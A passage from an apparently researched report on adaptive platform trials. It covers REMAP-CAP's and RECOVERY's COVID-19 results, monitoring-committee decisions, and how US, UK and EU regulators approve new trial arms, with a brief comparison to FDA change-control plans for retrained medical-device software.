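| Odds ratio for survival (95% probability interval) | 1.64 (1.14–2.35) | 2.01 (1.18–4.71) | – |

With the two drugs combined, 27% of patients died in hospital, compared with 36% of the controls, or about one fewer death for every 12 patients treated. The gap between medians of 10 and 0 days exaggerates the benefit. The control median was 0 because just over half of the controls either died or needed support for the full 21 days, so a modest improvement was enough to raise the median by many days. Among survivors, the medians were 14 days with tocilizumab, 15 with sarilumab and 13 with the control.

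Sarilumab's result depended heavily on borrowing from tocilizumab's. The model treated the two drugs as related, so similar results for both pulled their estimates together. Only 63 control patients could have received sarilumab instead, and 19 of them died (30%). A simple calculation from these deaths and the ten deaths on sarilumab gives a probability of about 82% that sarilumab improved survival. The full model, which also adjusted for differences between patients, gave 99.5%. Borrowing was easier to justify here than in the vemurafenib trial because the two drugs had the same target and were tested in the same disease.

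Most earlier randomised trials of these drugs in COVID-19 had found no clear benefit. Gordon and colleagues point out that many had excluded patients who already needed breathing support, whereas REMAP-CAP enrolled people within 24 hours of starting organ support. This difference is a plausible explanation, though the investigators offered it after seeing the results. Doctors knew which drug each patient was getting. This may have affected when they withdrew support but is unlikely to have affected deaths.

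Closing the corticosteroid domain made this result more useful. Of the patients who joined after 17 June and had treatment records, 93% received corticosteroids, so the trial mostly tested tocilizumab and sarilumab as additions to the new standard treatment.

### The trial since the emergency

REMAP-CAP has recruited more than 13,000 patients at over 300 hospitals and reported results from nine domains, according to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*. The treatments tested in those domains include vitamin C, simvastatin (a cholesterol drug) and drugs that act on the hormones controlling blood pressure. *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19*, a fuller report on the immune drugs, covers 133 hospitals in nine countries, compared with 113 hospitals in six countries in the first report. *Evaluating plasma ferritin and suPAR as treatable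 traits for critically ill patients* reanalyses the trial's data to test whether two blood markers could identify patients who benefit from anakinra. Researchers chose that question after the trial had reported, so any answer needs confirmation.

The trial now admits children as well as adults, and its model groups patients by whether they have COVID-19, influenza or a bacterial infection. The model thus treats COVID-19 as one of several causes of pneumonia, much as planned in the pandemic appendix, which provided for merging pandemic data into the ordinary model after an emergency.

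### An unknown cause and a foreseen outcome

REMAP-CAP's organisers wanted pandemic research to be planned, approved and practised beforehand. They came closest to achieving this with practice, because hospitals already knew the trial's forms, database and randomisation system. They could get only part of the approval in advance, because each new domain needed its own.

REMAP-CAP's organisers planned for a pandemic without knowing which virus would cause it. Their pandemic appendix assumes that any major respiratory pandemic will put people in intensive care with severe pneumonia, which was a safe assumption after earlier outbreaks of influenza and of two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. Years before anyone knew about COVID-19, the organisers used this assumption to decide which hospitals to recruit, which patients to enrol and which outcomes to measure.

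The plan was also more detailed for the disease they thought most likely.

| Domain | Plan for pandemic influenza | Plan for another virus |
|---|---|---|
| Corticosteroids | Include, using data from earlier influenza patients | Include, starting without earlier data |
| Antivirals | Include drugs that work against the new strain, using earlier data | Leave out, since the drugs work only against influenza |
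| Length of macrolide treatment | Include, using earlier data | Include, starting without earlier data |
| New domains | Start without earlier data | Start without earlier data |

A coronavirus therefore left the investigators with two usable drug domains instead of three, and with no earlier data to build on in either.

Broad outcomes helped the investigators deal with aspects of the disease they had not planned for. The appendix included no domain for drugs that prevent blood clots, but they added one during the pandemic. They did not need a new main outcome, because harm from clots would show up as deaths or longer organ support. According to ISRCTN, they also extended the trial beyond intensive care to other patients in hospital with COVID-19. The appendix had allowed for this by letting them relax the entry conditions.

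A different kind of epidemic would have been much harder to accommodate. The appendix lists Zika among the outbreaks that influenced thinking about pandemic research. Zika is usually mild in adults but can cause severe birth defects when it infects pregnant women. Intensive care units would have seen few of the people affected, and counting days without organ support would have missed the main harm. Investigators would have needed different hospitals, different patients and a different outcome, which amounts to a new core protocol rather than another domain appendix.

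## RECOVERY: a simple protocol that added arms during an emergency

On 9 March 2020, the day REMAP-CAP enrolled its first COVID-19 patient, researchers at the University of Oxford began drafting the protocol for RECOVERY, a British platform trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. RECOVERY had no pandemic appendix and no hospitals that already knew its forms. Yet by mid-June its investigators had compared dexamethasone with usual care in 6,425 patients, while REMAP-CAP had recruited 403 to its corticosteroid domain. RECOVERY could recruit from whole hospitals rather than only intensive care units, but its investigators also asked far less of the staff who enrolled patients.

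### From first draft to first result

The investigators wanted to start recruiting before hospital admissions began to rise, according to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022), written by the committee's members.

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Investigators begin drafting the protocol. |
| 13 March | They submit it for ethical and regulatory review. |
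| 17 March | The trial receives its first authorisation. |
| 19 March | The first patient joins. |
| 31 March | The data monitoring committee meets for the first time, with 151 patients enrolled at 30 hospitals. |
| 8 June | Recruitment to dexamethasone closes. |
| 16 June | Investigators announce that dexamethasone reduces deaths, and British hospitals adopt it the same day. |

The trial opened ten days after the first draft and produced its most important result 89 days after that.

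### What the investigators left out

RECOVERY was modelled on ISIS-2, a 1980s heart attack trial whose organisers had minimised the work of enrolling a patient so that busy wards could take part. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) describes how RECOVERY's investigators did the same. Patients received a three-page leaflet, and staff trained themselves in 20 minutes. Staff filled in a one-page form when a patient joined and another when the patient died, went home or reached 28 days.

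Under the first protocol of the RECOVERY trial (2020), any adult in hospital with a positive test could join unless a doctor thought their medical history made it too risky. The doctor recorded which of the trial's drugs were unavailable or unsuitable, and the computer assigned one of the remaining options. If a patient was too ill to consent and no relative was immediately available, an independent doctor could consent on their behalf. Pharmacies supplied licensed drugs from ordinary stock. Central staff did not routinely check the trial's forms against medical records, which takes up much of the budget in many drug trials.

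The main outcome was originally death in hospital. On 7 April the investigators changed it to death within 28 days of randomisation, which also counts people who die after going home. They had not seen any results broken down by treatment, so they could not have chosen the new outcome to favour a drug.

Hospital staff could not have traced every discharged patient, so the investigators used each patient's unique National Health Service (NHS) number to link participants to more than 40 national datasets, including death registrations and hospital records. With these records, they filled gaps in the forms, followed patients who moved between hospitals and checked the main outcome against an independent source. In the dexamethasone comparison, information on the main and secondary outcomes was 99.9% complete.

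The trial also had national backing. A government advisory group on new respiratory viruses recommended the first treatments, public funders paid for the trial, and the national clinical research network supported the hospitals. At its peak, 185 British sites took part. Recruitment passed 400 patients a day in April 2020 and 500 a day in January 2021. About one in ten people in hospital with COVID-19 in the United Kingdom joined during the first wave.

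### Arms in and out

The first protocol allowed for new arms and had three drug arms to begin with: dexamethasone, the HIV treatment lopinavir–ritonavir, and inhaled interferon beta, an antiviral protein that the investigators never started testing. They soon added the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine and the antibiotic azithromycin. The computer assigned two patients to usual care for every one assigned to a given drug, the ratio the square-root rule gives for four drugs.

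The table covers most of the RECOVERY trial's COVID-19 treatments. It combines the version history in the trial's current protocol (2025) with recruitment figures from its *Development Safety Update Report (DSUR)* (2026). The third column gives the number of days from the date of the protocol version that introduced a treatment to the start of recruitment.

| Treatment | Protocol version | Days to start | Recruitment closed | Patients compared | Effect on deaths |
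|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone | 1.0, March 2020 | 6 | June 2020 | 6,425 | Fewer among patients on oxygen or a ventilator |
| Lopinavir–ritonavir | 1.0, March 2020 | 6 | June 2020 | 5,040 | No clear effect |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 2.0, March 2020 | 4 | June 2020 | 4,716 | No benefit; more deaths at six months |
| Azithromycin | 3.0, April 2020 | 0 | November 2020 | 7,763 | No clear effect |
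| Tocilizumab | 4.0, April 2020 | 9 | January 2021 (adults) | 4,116 | Fewer |
| Plasma from recovered patients | 6.0, May 2020 | 14 | January 2021 | 11,558 | No clear effect |
| Casirivimab and imdevimab | 9.0, September 2020 | 8 | May 2021 | 9,785 | Fewer among patients without their own antibodies |
| Aspirin | 10.0, October 2020 | 6 | March 2021 | 14,892 | No clear effect |
| Colchicine | 11.0, November 2020 | 8 | March 2021 | 11,340 | No clear effect |
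| Baricitinib | 13.0, January 2021 | 7 | December 2021 | 8,156 | Fewer |
| Higher-dose corticosteroids | 15.0, April 2021 | 43 | March 2024 | 1,749 | More among patients on no more than simple oxygen |
| Empagliflozin | 16.0, July 2021 | 23 | March 2023 | 4,271 | No clear effect |
| Sotrovimab | 21.0, December 2021 | 14 | March 2024 | 1,723 | Fewer in some patients |

Every treatment in the table that entered the protocol in the trial's first year reached its first patient within two weeks of the protocol's date. Some others were slower, such as immunoglobulin for children (an infusion of donated antibodies), which took about 11 weeks. STAMPEDE's team took roughly as long to open the abiraterone arm after submitting it. These figures exclude the time spent choosing a drug and securing supplies.

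The early drugs competed for patients, because each person could receive only one of them. When the first wave faded after eight to ten weeks, nobody knew whether there would be a second, and assigning patients to a drug that was probably useless left fewer patients for the others. From April 2020, the investigators therefore randomised patients separately for most new treatments, much like the domains in REMAP-CAP. A patient could join the comparisons of aspirin, colchicine and an antibody treatment at once, so each comparison could recruit around 10,000 people or more without slowing the rest.

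Arms closed for different reasons. The dexamethasone arm reached its planned size. For lopinavir–ritonavir and later colchicine, the investigators asked the monitoring committee to assess whether continuing was futile. During a routine review, the committee found that higher-dose corticosteroids were harming patients who needed no breathing support beyond simple oxygen, and the trial stopped recruiting those patients in May 2022. Some of the last COVID-19 comparisons had too few patients. Only 137 joined the one for nirmatrelvir–ritonavir (Paxlovid), so its lack of a clear effect provides almost no information about the drug.

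### Dexamethasone

Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) reported the final dexamethasone results. The rate ratio in the table compares death rates over 28 days, adjusted for age.

| Breathing support when joining | Deaths on dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive ventilation | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
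| Oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| None | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |
| All patients | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |

After adjustment for age, the drug prevented about one death for every eight patients treated on a ventilator and one for every 24 treated on oxygen. Patients who needed neither did not benefit and may have been harmed. A plausible explanation is that the immune system still has to control the virus early in the illness, while inflammation causes most of the damage later.

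The original analysis plan did not include the age adjustment. The investigators added it when they noticed that patients on dexamethasone were, by chance, on average 1.1 years older than the controls. For the overall result, a rough calculation from the unadjusted deaths gives a ratio of 0.88. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 1.5% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% after adjustment. The result for ventilated patients is much too strong to depend on the adjustment, and a later analysis of seven corticosteroid trials in critically ill patients, including RECOVERY, confirmed the benefit.

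### When the monitoring committee spoke

STAMPEDE, I-SPY 2 and REMAP-CAP had numerical rules for closing an arm, but RECOVERY's monitoring committee did not. Its charter required the committee to say when the evidence on deaths was strong and precise enough to "affect national and global treatment strategies".

As a rough standard, the committee's members would not consider stopping early for benefit unless the reduction in deaths was at least 3 to 3.5 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. This let them look at the data often, and they met every two weeks until the end of July 2020. For a useless drug, the probability of reaching three standard errors in the direction of benefit is about 0.13% at any one look. Over 20 looks, the probability of reaching it at least once is at most 2.7%, and actually lower because successive looks share most of their data.

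This standard was stricter than REMAP-CAP's. On 28 May, with 1,998 patients assigned to dexamethasone, deaths were 14% lower than with usual care, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. Under neutral starting assumptions, that corresponds to a 99.5% probability of benefit, above the 99% efficacy threshold REMAP-CAP used for immune drugs. RECOVERY's committee did not announce anything because the drug appeared to harm patients who were not on oxygen, and the members wanted complete follow-up before doctors acted on the result.

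The steering committee, which could not see the data, closed the arm 11 days later because recruitment had passed the number needed. It had calculated that 2,000 patients on a drug and 4,000 controls would give a 90% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 16%.

By 13 May, 1,387 patients had joined the hydroxychloroquine arm. Their death rate was slightly higher than the controls', though the difference could easily have been chance. STAMPEDE's first hurdle would have closed an arm doing any worse than the control, but RECOVERY's committee let this one continue. Doctors around the world were prescribing hydroxychloroquine, and the FDA had authorised its emergency use, so a weak negative result was unlikely to change doctors' minds.

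On 22 May *The Lancet* published a study of hospital records that linked the drug to a 34% increase in deaths. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, told the investigators to stop recruiting to the arm immediately and asked for the trial's interim death figures. After a holiday weekend of negotiation, the committee kept the figures confidential and recruitment continued. By 4 June the data had effectively excluded even a modest benefit. The investigators closed the arm and announced the result the next day, the same day *The Lancet*'s study was retracted. The FDA withdrew its authorisation for the drug ten days later.

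The regulator may have been right to worry, although it had relied on bad evidence. After six months, 33.3% of patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine had died, compared with 30.2% of controls. Continuing after 13 May exposed 174 more people to the drug, but it produced a result that quickly changed treatment guidelines.

Deciding whether to continue the tocilizumab comparison was harder, because this time the outside evidence came from a good randomised trial. On 19 November 2020, REMAP-CAP's investigators announced that the drug had met their efficacy threshold, without saying how large the benefit was. RECOVERY had 1,858 patients in its own comparison, and its committee recommended continuing. The committee recommended this again in December, after combining all the available trials and finding the evidence inconclusive. The final results, from 4,116 patients, confirmed that tocilizumab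 saves lives, including among patients already taking dexamethasone.

RECOVERY's committee had less evidence than REMAP-CAP's steering committee had when it stopped testing corticosteroids in June. The November press release covered 303 critically ill patients and gave no effect size. Even so, about 1,100 more people were assigned to usual care alone before the arm closed. That was a real drawback, and the case for accepting it depends on how much more doctors learned about patients outside intensive care.

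A fixed threshold lets outsiders check that a committee is following its own rules. RECOVERY's approach gave its committee more room to use judgement about incomplete follow-up, conflicting subgroup results and what would convince doctors, but regulators had to trust people whose reasoning they could not see. Sandercock and colleagues recommend explaining the committee's role to regulators early and publishing its members' names.

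### Casirivimab and imdevimab

The investigators added this pair of laboratory-made antibodies, which stop the virus entering cells, in a protocol dated 10 September 2020, and patients began joining on 18 September. According to *Casirivimab and imdevimab in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, 127 British hospitals took part, and the investigators first analysed patients who had no detectable antibodies of their own, then all patients. Blood samples taken at enrolment helped identify the first group. The investigators had begun collecting these samples in July for an arm testing plasma from recovered patients, which shared a randomisation with the antibodies.

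Six weeks after the arm opened, the manufacturer, Regeneron, reported that the monitoring board of its own trial had advised pausing recruitment of patients on ventilators or high-flow oxygen because of a possible safety problem. RECOVERY's committee reviewed its data on 5 November and recommended continuing. Two days later its chair spoke in confidence with the chair of the Regeneron trial's board, and the committee again recommended continuing for all patients. The MHRA still wanted to see deaths by treatment group. It eventually accepted a list of the outcomes the committee had reviewed and the combined number of deaths in both groups.

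Recruitment ended on 22 May 2021, eight months after it began. The treatment reduced deaths among patients without their own antibodies, regardless of the breathing support they were receiving. If the committee had followed Regeneron's board, the trial would have lost the evidence on the sickest patients. *Passive immunotherapy for adults hospitalized with COVID-19* questions how widely the result applies, because only a quarter of RECOVERY's participants received the antiviral remdesivir and the death rate among those without antibodies was higher than in other studies.

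### Limits of a simple trial

Everyone in RECOVERY knew which treatment each patient was getting. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* lists this among the trial's weaknesses, along with the lack of a defined standard of care, the grouping of several levels of oxygen support, and high mortality among the controls. Buccheri and colleagues explain that the open-label design allowed the trial to start quickly. As in REMAP-CAP, it is unlikely to have affected deaths. Horby and colleagues found that mortality among the controls matched the national rate for hospital patients at the time. But grouping patients on a simple mask with those on non-invasive ventilation gives doctors a less precise answer about who benefits.

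Staff had to report a serious medical event only if they suspected a trial drug had caused it. They reported four in the main dexamethasone comparison. This is a poor way to detect a small increase in a common complication, since no single case looks suspicious. The investigators added questions to the forms when they had a specific concern, such as abnormal heart rhythms with hydroxychloroquine. For other harms, they relied on comparing the groups. Such a comparison, using linked records, later showed that 21.4% of patients assigned to dexamethasone had a major infection other than COVID-19 within six months, compared with 19.1% of controls. Mild side effects would still have gone unrecorded, and the 98 pregnant women who joined in the first two years were too few for separate conclusions.

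RECOVERY's dependence on British institutions is a harder objection to answer. Buccheri and colleagues point to TASTE, a Swedish-led trial that recruited 7,244 heart attack patients in under three years through a national heart registry. But Sweden also has personal identification numbers and good national records, so TASTE is evidence that the method can work in similar health systems. RECOVERY has since expanded to countries including Nepal, Ghana and Indonesia, where investigators can run the same simple trial but may have to rely more on the hospital forms.

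### Influenza and other pneumonia

By 2026 RECOVERY had completed 20 comparisons, 16 in COVID-19 and four in a related inflammatory condition in children. Five treatments reduced deaths from COVID-19, and their benefits lasted for at least six months. The trial is now testing the antivirals baloxavir and oseltamivir in influenza, and dexamethasone in influenza and other community-acquired pneumonia.

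These comparisons started much more slowly. The influenza treatments entered the protocol in November 2021, but the first patient joined only in March 2023. The pneumonia comparison took 117 days from its protocol date to its first patient. The committee's chair reported the latest patient numbers in a May 2026 letter, *RECOVERY trial DMC report* (Sandercock, 2026): 1,361 for baloxavir, 458 for oseltamivir, 571 for dexamethasone in influenza and 1,930 for dexamethasone in pneumonia. None of the four comparisons had reported results.

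Deaths are also much rarer than in 2020. About 5% of the pneumonia patients have died. At that rate, detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths with the standards used for dexamethasone in COVID-19 would take more than 25,000 patients, or about 30 years at the current pace. Detecting a one-third reduction, which earlier trials have not ruled out, would take about 8,500 patients and ten years. The influenza comparisons can produce an answer sooner because length of hospital stay is a second main outcome.

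In March 2026, REMAP-CAP's investigators told RECOVERY's investigators in confidence that they had suspended oseltamivir in critically ill adults. The drug had crossed their threshold for inferiority, and there were signs it might be harmful. RECOVERY's committee again chose to continue, and reaffirmed the decision in June after seeing data on 443 patients (Sandercock, 2026, *RECOVERY trial DMC report in response to presentation of REMAP CAP oseltamivir*). The two trials study different patients, since 87% of those in RECOVERY's oseltamivir comparison were not on any form of ventilation when they joined. But only 19 of the 456 patients in that comparison had died by the end of March, too few to show whether the drug was helping or harming them.

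## What approval a new arm still needs

A new arm still needs approval, despite the common claim that a regulator who approves a master protocol also approves the arms that investigators add later. Each new drug entered RECOVERY through a new version of the protocol, which the regulator and an ethics committee had to approve first. They were quick because of the emergency, and in the first year of the pandemic most of the added drugs reached their first patient within two weeks of entering the protocol.

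Closing an arm under the protocol's own stopping rules, as STAMPEDE's investigators did with celecoxib, needs no new approval because reviewers have already approved those rules. Adding a drug partway through a trial still does, because the original reviewers may never have heard of it.

### Three kinds of agreement

"The protocol allows new arms" can mean three different things.

| Agreement | What reviewers accept | Example |
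|---|---|---|
| In principle | Investigators may add arms to this trial | FOCUS4's provision for future comparisons |
| On the rules | How investigators will test and analyse any new arm | NCI-MATCH's common outcome, sample size and threshold for success |
| Permission to start | This drug, at this dose, in these patients | Approval of STAMPEDE's abiraterone arm in autumn 2011 |

A regulator that approves a master protocol can agree in principle to new arms and accept many of the rules for them, but it normally still reviews each arm before that arm starts. By then, investigators can supply details they did not have at the beginning, such as the dose, the known side effects, which patients should not take the drug and what participants need to know before they consent.

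### United States: 30 days before the start

An American sponsor who wants to test an unapproved drug in people files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. In its 2026 draft guidance, the FDA asks for a new IND for each master protocol and usually treats a new substudy as an amendment to that IND. The sponsor should submit the amendment at least 30 days before starting the substudy, so the agency can consider the risks of the new drug, dose or patient group. The sponsor should also give the FDA's project manager at least 48 hours' notice of the submission.

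The sponsor can go ahead once an ethics committee has agreed, unless the FDA has imposed a clinical hold, which is an order to delay or stop a study. The FDA does not normally send a letter of approval.

The 30-day wait is longer than the FDA's regulations require for most amendments. A sponsor can usually act on an amendment as soon as it has sent the change to the agency and an ethics committee has approved it. Thirty days is the waiting period for a new IND, so on timing the FDA treats a new substudy more like a new trial than a change to an existing one.

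The sponsor saves some work on the application. The FDA expects most drugs in a master protocol to have already been tested in humans and to have their own INDs. With written permission from the drug's owner, the sponsor can refer to the drug's existing IND for the laboratory findings, manufacturing standards and earlier clinical results.

When a trial covers diseases that different FDA divisions review, the sponsor may file a separate IND for each substudy. If such a trial has five substudies and the sponsor adds a sixth, it must file one new IND and send notices to the six existing ones (the master protocol's and the five earlier substudies'). If the sponsor later amends the master protocol, it must send a notice to each of the six substudy INDs.

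Whichever way the sponsor files, the FDA can put a partial hold on one substudy, for example if its dose looks dangerous, and let the others continue. If the problem is in something every substudy uses, such as the consent procedure, the agency can put the whole trial on hold.

A new arm can also change the legal position of the arms already in the trial. Some studies of drugs already on the market do not need an IND. A master protocol is exempt only if every substudy qualifies, so if the sponsor adds one arm that does not, the entire trial needs an IND, which the sponsor should file before making the change.

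The FDA recommends that a single central committee conduct the ethical review of the master protocol and its consent documents. This spares each hospital's own committee from repeating the work, but the central committee still has to review the new arm.

Sponsors may skip the wait only to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants, and can notify the FDA and the ethics committee afterwards. This lets a sponsor lower a dangerous dose or stop giving a drug the same day. The exception would be hard to use for introducing a new drug, which usually adds a risk.

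### United Kingdom: from amendments to modifications

Until April 2026, British investigators added an arm by submitting a substantial amendment. Love and colleagues advise investigators to state in the first protocol that they may add comparisons, because this makes later amendments easier.

FOCUS4's team planned for new comparisons from the start and met the regulator before applying. The regulator agreed in principle that future comparisons could come under a single authorisation, but Schiavone and colleagues report that it asked for a full submission for each one, so the team still needed permission to start any new comparison.

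Joining a platform can add a review that a separate trial would not need. One of STAMPEDE's later comparisons tested radiotherapy rather than a drug, but the medicines regulator still had to approve it because other comparisons in the same protocol involved drugs.

An amendment adding an arm could receive lighter ethical review than a new trial. British ethics committees passed these amendments to sub-committees. Love and colleagues, who run platform trials themselves, would prefer a full committee to consider each new comparison, with the investigators present. This would mean extra work for them, so their preference suggests that they do not regard a new arm as a minor change.

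STAMPEDE's team spent 20 months adding an abiraterone arm, but formal review by the regulator and ethics committee took less than two of them. Even complete pre-authorisation would therefore have shortened the process by less than a tenth.

*The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) came into force on 28 April 2026. Amendments are now called modifications, and substantial modifications are classed as Route A or Route B. Route A covers changes likely to substantially affect participants' safety or rights, or the reliability of the data. Route B covers changes that the MHRA, the medicines regulator, is willing to approve automatically.

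A new arm normally belongs in Route A. In its *Update to amendment terminology*, the Health Research Authority (HRA), which coordinates ethical review, gives "addition of a trial arm or placebo group" as an example of a substantial modification. The MHRA's full list of Route B changes, in *Route B substantial modifications in Modifying a Clinical Trial Approval* (2026), does not mention new arms.

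| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Adding an arm or placebo group | Changing the trial's primary objective; changing the design in a way that affects the statistics |
| MHRA's role | Full review | Automatic approval within 14 days, if the change qualifies |
| Ethics committee's role | Review | The same review as for Route A |
| Time limit for the joint decision | 35 days | 35 days if the ethics committee must review the change |

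The 35 days begin once staff have checked that the application is complete, which can take another seven days. If the authorities turn the application down, the sponsor has one chance to supply more information, according to the MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines*. The sponsor has 60 days to reply and the authorities then have ten to decide, so the whole process could take 112 days, though the MHRA expects almost all applications to take less.

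In principle, an international platform trial could use Route B to add a new arm without full MHRA review. A change can qualify for this route if a regulator in the European Union, the wider European Economic Area or the United States has already approved it based on the same documents. The drug must not be in its first human trial, the sponsor must not know of any significant new safety concerns, and the application must contain nothing specific to the United Kingdom.

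Few new arms are likely to benefit from Route B. Every change in an application must qualify, and changes to drug labels do not, because the MHRA regards labels as specific to the United Kingdom. An arm that needs new labels would therefore probably be ineligible. Even if an arm qualified, its new consent documents would need ethical review, and the sponsor could not start until the joint decision. The HRA's *Clinical trials regulations* confirms that ethics committees continue to review all substantial modifications. The MHRA's *Route B substantial modifications* (2026) reports that applications in a pilot of the scheme took seven days on average, but this speed is little help while the sponsor is still waiting for the ethics committee.

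The new rules also apply to older trials. According to the MHRA's *Clinical trials regulations transitional arrangements*, the date on which a sponsor applies for a modification determines which rules apply, so STAMPEDE's investigators would have to follow the new rules for their next arm. Sponsors must also consider whether a change alters the original approval so much that it amounts to a new trial, which would need a new application.

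### European Union: a new arm filed as a new trial

EU-SolidAct, a European platform trial in hospital patients with COVID-19, began with Bari-SolidAct, a comparison of the drug baricitinib. To add an arm for another drug, bemcentinib, its investigators filed a separate trial in April 2022, AXL-SolidAct, which referred to the existing master protocol. They did this on the advice of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which they had asked how to submit a trial with several arms. This advice later became part of formal European guidance.

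*Experiences and challenges with the new European Clinical Trials Regulation* (Patrick-Brown, Bourner and colleagues, 2024) describes what approval involved for AXL-SolidAct. It was one of the first multinational trials to apply through the European Union's single online system for trial applications, which was new at the time.

| | Bari-SolidAct, original application (2021) | AXL-SolidAct (2022) |
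|---|---|---|
| System | Old | New |
| Countries | 14 | 10 |
| Documents | Fewer than 200 | 535 |
| Median time to approval | 158 days | 80 days |

The new arm took half as long to approve as the original trial, partly because many of the countries were using an accelerated COVID-19 timetable. A substantial modification in the same system could take 60 to 80 days, so filing separately probably added little to the wait.

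The investigators submitted about 54 documents per country for the new arm, compared with fewer than 15 for the original trial. Much of the increase came from the new system, which required forms such as a suitability form for each hospital and a declaration of interests from each investigator. But the new contracts were needed because the investigators had filed the arm as a separate trial. The system allowed one contract per application number, so many hospitals already in the platform had to negotiate again from the beginning, although the conditions for taking part had not changed.

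Separate filing also left the master protocol attached to Bari-SolidAct. Once that trial ends, nobody can amend its documents. The investigators expected that they would need a substantial modification to move the master protocol to AXL-SolidAct, and would then have to modify any other arms to match. A platform whose first arm closes early could face this problem while its later arms are still recruiting.

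Adding the arm to the existing trial might have been no easier. In the new system, a pending change to one arm blocked changes to the others, which somewhat supports the EMA's advice. A modification could also require more documents than the new arm had. When results from RECOVERY led the investigators to stop enrolling some of Bari-SolidAct's patients, they had to submit a complete set of nearly 800 documents.

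Small mistakes also caused long delays. The AXL-SolidAct team missed a deadline for a minor change to an Italian insurance document, and the system removed Italy from the application. The team had to resubmit the Italian documents from the start, which added four months. Patrick-Brown and colleagues base their account on three infectious disease studies in the system's first year, so some of the technical faults may have been fixed since, though the rule of one contract per application was a policy, not a technical fault.

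### How much sponsors settle in advance

The EMA gives confidential advice to sponsors who are planning trials, which shows how much regulators are willing to agree to beforehand. Nguyen, Kästel and colleagues (2026), in *The use of complex clinical trials*, reviewed this advice for 29 trials with several drugs, several diseases or both, using files from the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, the German agency for vaccines and biological medicines. Sixteen of the trials allowed new arms, but many sponsors gave no details of when or how they would add them.

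| What the sponsor proposed | Number of trials (of 16) |
|---|---|
| **When to add an arm** | |
| No details | 8 |
| After review by a committee | 3 |
| After phase 1 testing | 2 |
| After finding a suitable dose for phase 2 | 1 |
| After the previous arms finished recruiting | 1 |
| When a treatment became available for testing | 1 |
| **How to add an arm** | |
| No details | 7 |
| Protocol amendment | 5 |
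| Appendix | 2 |
| Sub-protocol | 1 |
| On the basis of emerging data | 1 |

Half the sponsors were therefore asking for agreement in principle without proposing a rule on timing. Some may have added one later, since 19 of the 29 trials were still being planned when their sponsors sought advice. The sample also comes from one agency's files, and the search could have missed trials whose sponsors described them in different terms.

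Nguyen and colleagues report that sponsors generally submit a new arm for review as a substantial modification, whatever the master protocol already specifies. Regulators wanted new arms planned thoroughly in advance, but they also wanted sponsors to justify the treatment and dose when proposing each arm. They asked which control patients the sponsor would use and how it would limit false positives.

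In one case, regulators could not agree on a general rule for future arms. A sponsor planned to match cancer drugs to tumour biomarkers and argued that each arm was in effect an independent trial, so the statistical standard did not need to become stricter as the number of arms grew. The regulators accepted this for drugs aimed at different biomarkers, but not for drugs that work in the same way or for new combinations of drugs already in the trial. Since nobody yet knew which kind the future arms would be, the regulators said they would need more information before the sponsor added any.

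In another case, the sponsor of a phase 3 trial planned to add a fourth arm to the original three. The regulators worried that a promising or risky new drug would change which patients were willing to join, and so distort the comparisons already under way. They suggested waiting until the other arms had finished recruiting. Waiting would protect the existing comparisons but give up much of the advantage of running arms side by side. Because the sponsor had given no further details of the new arm, the regulators recommended that it come back for more advice.

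Platforms have grown despite this caution. Of the 29 trials, 21 went ahead, and the completed platform trials among them added between one and 12 arms, with a median of 4.5.

### Changes that regulators do approve in advance

American rules for medical devices come closer to pre-authorisation. Companies often want to retrain AI software after it goes on sale, and a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. In 2022 Congress authorised the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each.

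In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks companies for a three-part plan. The company describes the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out how it will make and test each one, including the data it will use and the results the new version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that finds 90% of strokes on brain scans, and expects hospitals to start using a new type of scanner. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from the new scanner and release the new version, provided that version still finds at least 90% of strokes on both types of scanner and raises no more false alarms than before. Under the plan, the company could not release a version that found only 86%. A version that also looked for brain tumours would have a new purpose, so it would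 need a new submission however well it performed.

The company has to describe the changes beforehand because the FDA reviews them as part of the plan, and reviewers cannot judge the risks of a change that nobody has specified. Fixing the tests and pass marks in advance also prevents the company from retraining the device and then choosing whichever test the new version passes. The changes must be limited so that the evidence for the original device remains relevant. Good results in detecting strokes on one scanner are a reasonable starting point for detecting them on another, but they provide little evidence about detecting tumours.

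The MHRA applies a similar idea to trials through Route B, by deciding in advance which kinds of change it does not need to examine individually. These include some major changes to a trial's aims and statistics, as long as the sponsor knows of no significant new safety concerns. A new drug arm is harder to exempt from individual review because its risks depend on the drug and dose. Investigators also cannot test the drug against a pass mark before giving it to anyone, whereas a company can test retrained software on stored scans.

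Investigators can come closer to advance approval if they already know which drug they may want to add. Before the 2026 rules, according to slides published by the ECMC, a British network of experimental cancer centres, the MHRA let investigators use an additional drug later if the first protocol had discussed it and given an adequate rationale and safety measures, provided that no new information had made it unsafe. If they first proposed the drug in an amendment, the MHRA might treat the result as a new trial. This approach suits drugs that are well understood when a trial opens. It would have been little help with abiraterone, because STAMPEDE opened more than five years before the trial that showed the drug could extend patients' lives.

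## Comparing a late arm fairly

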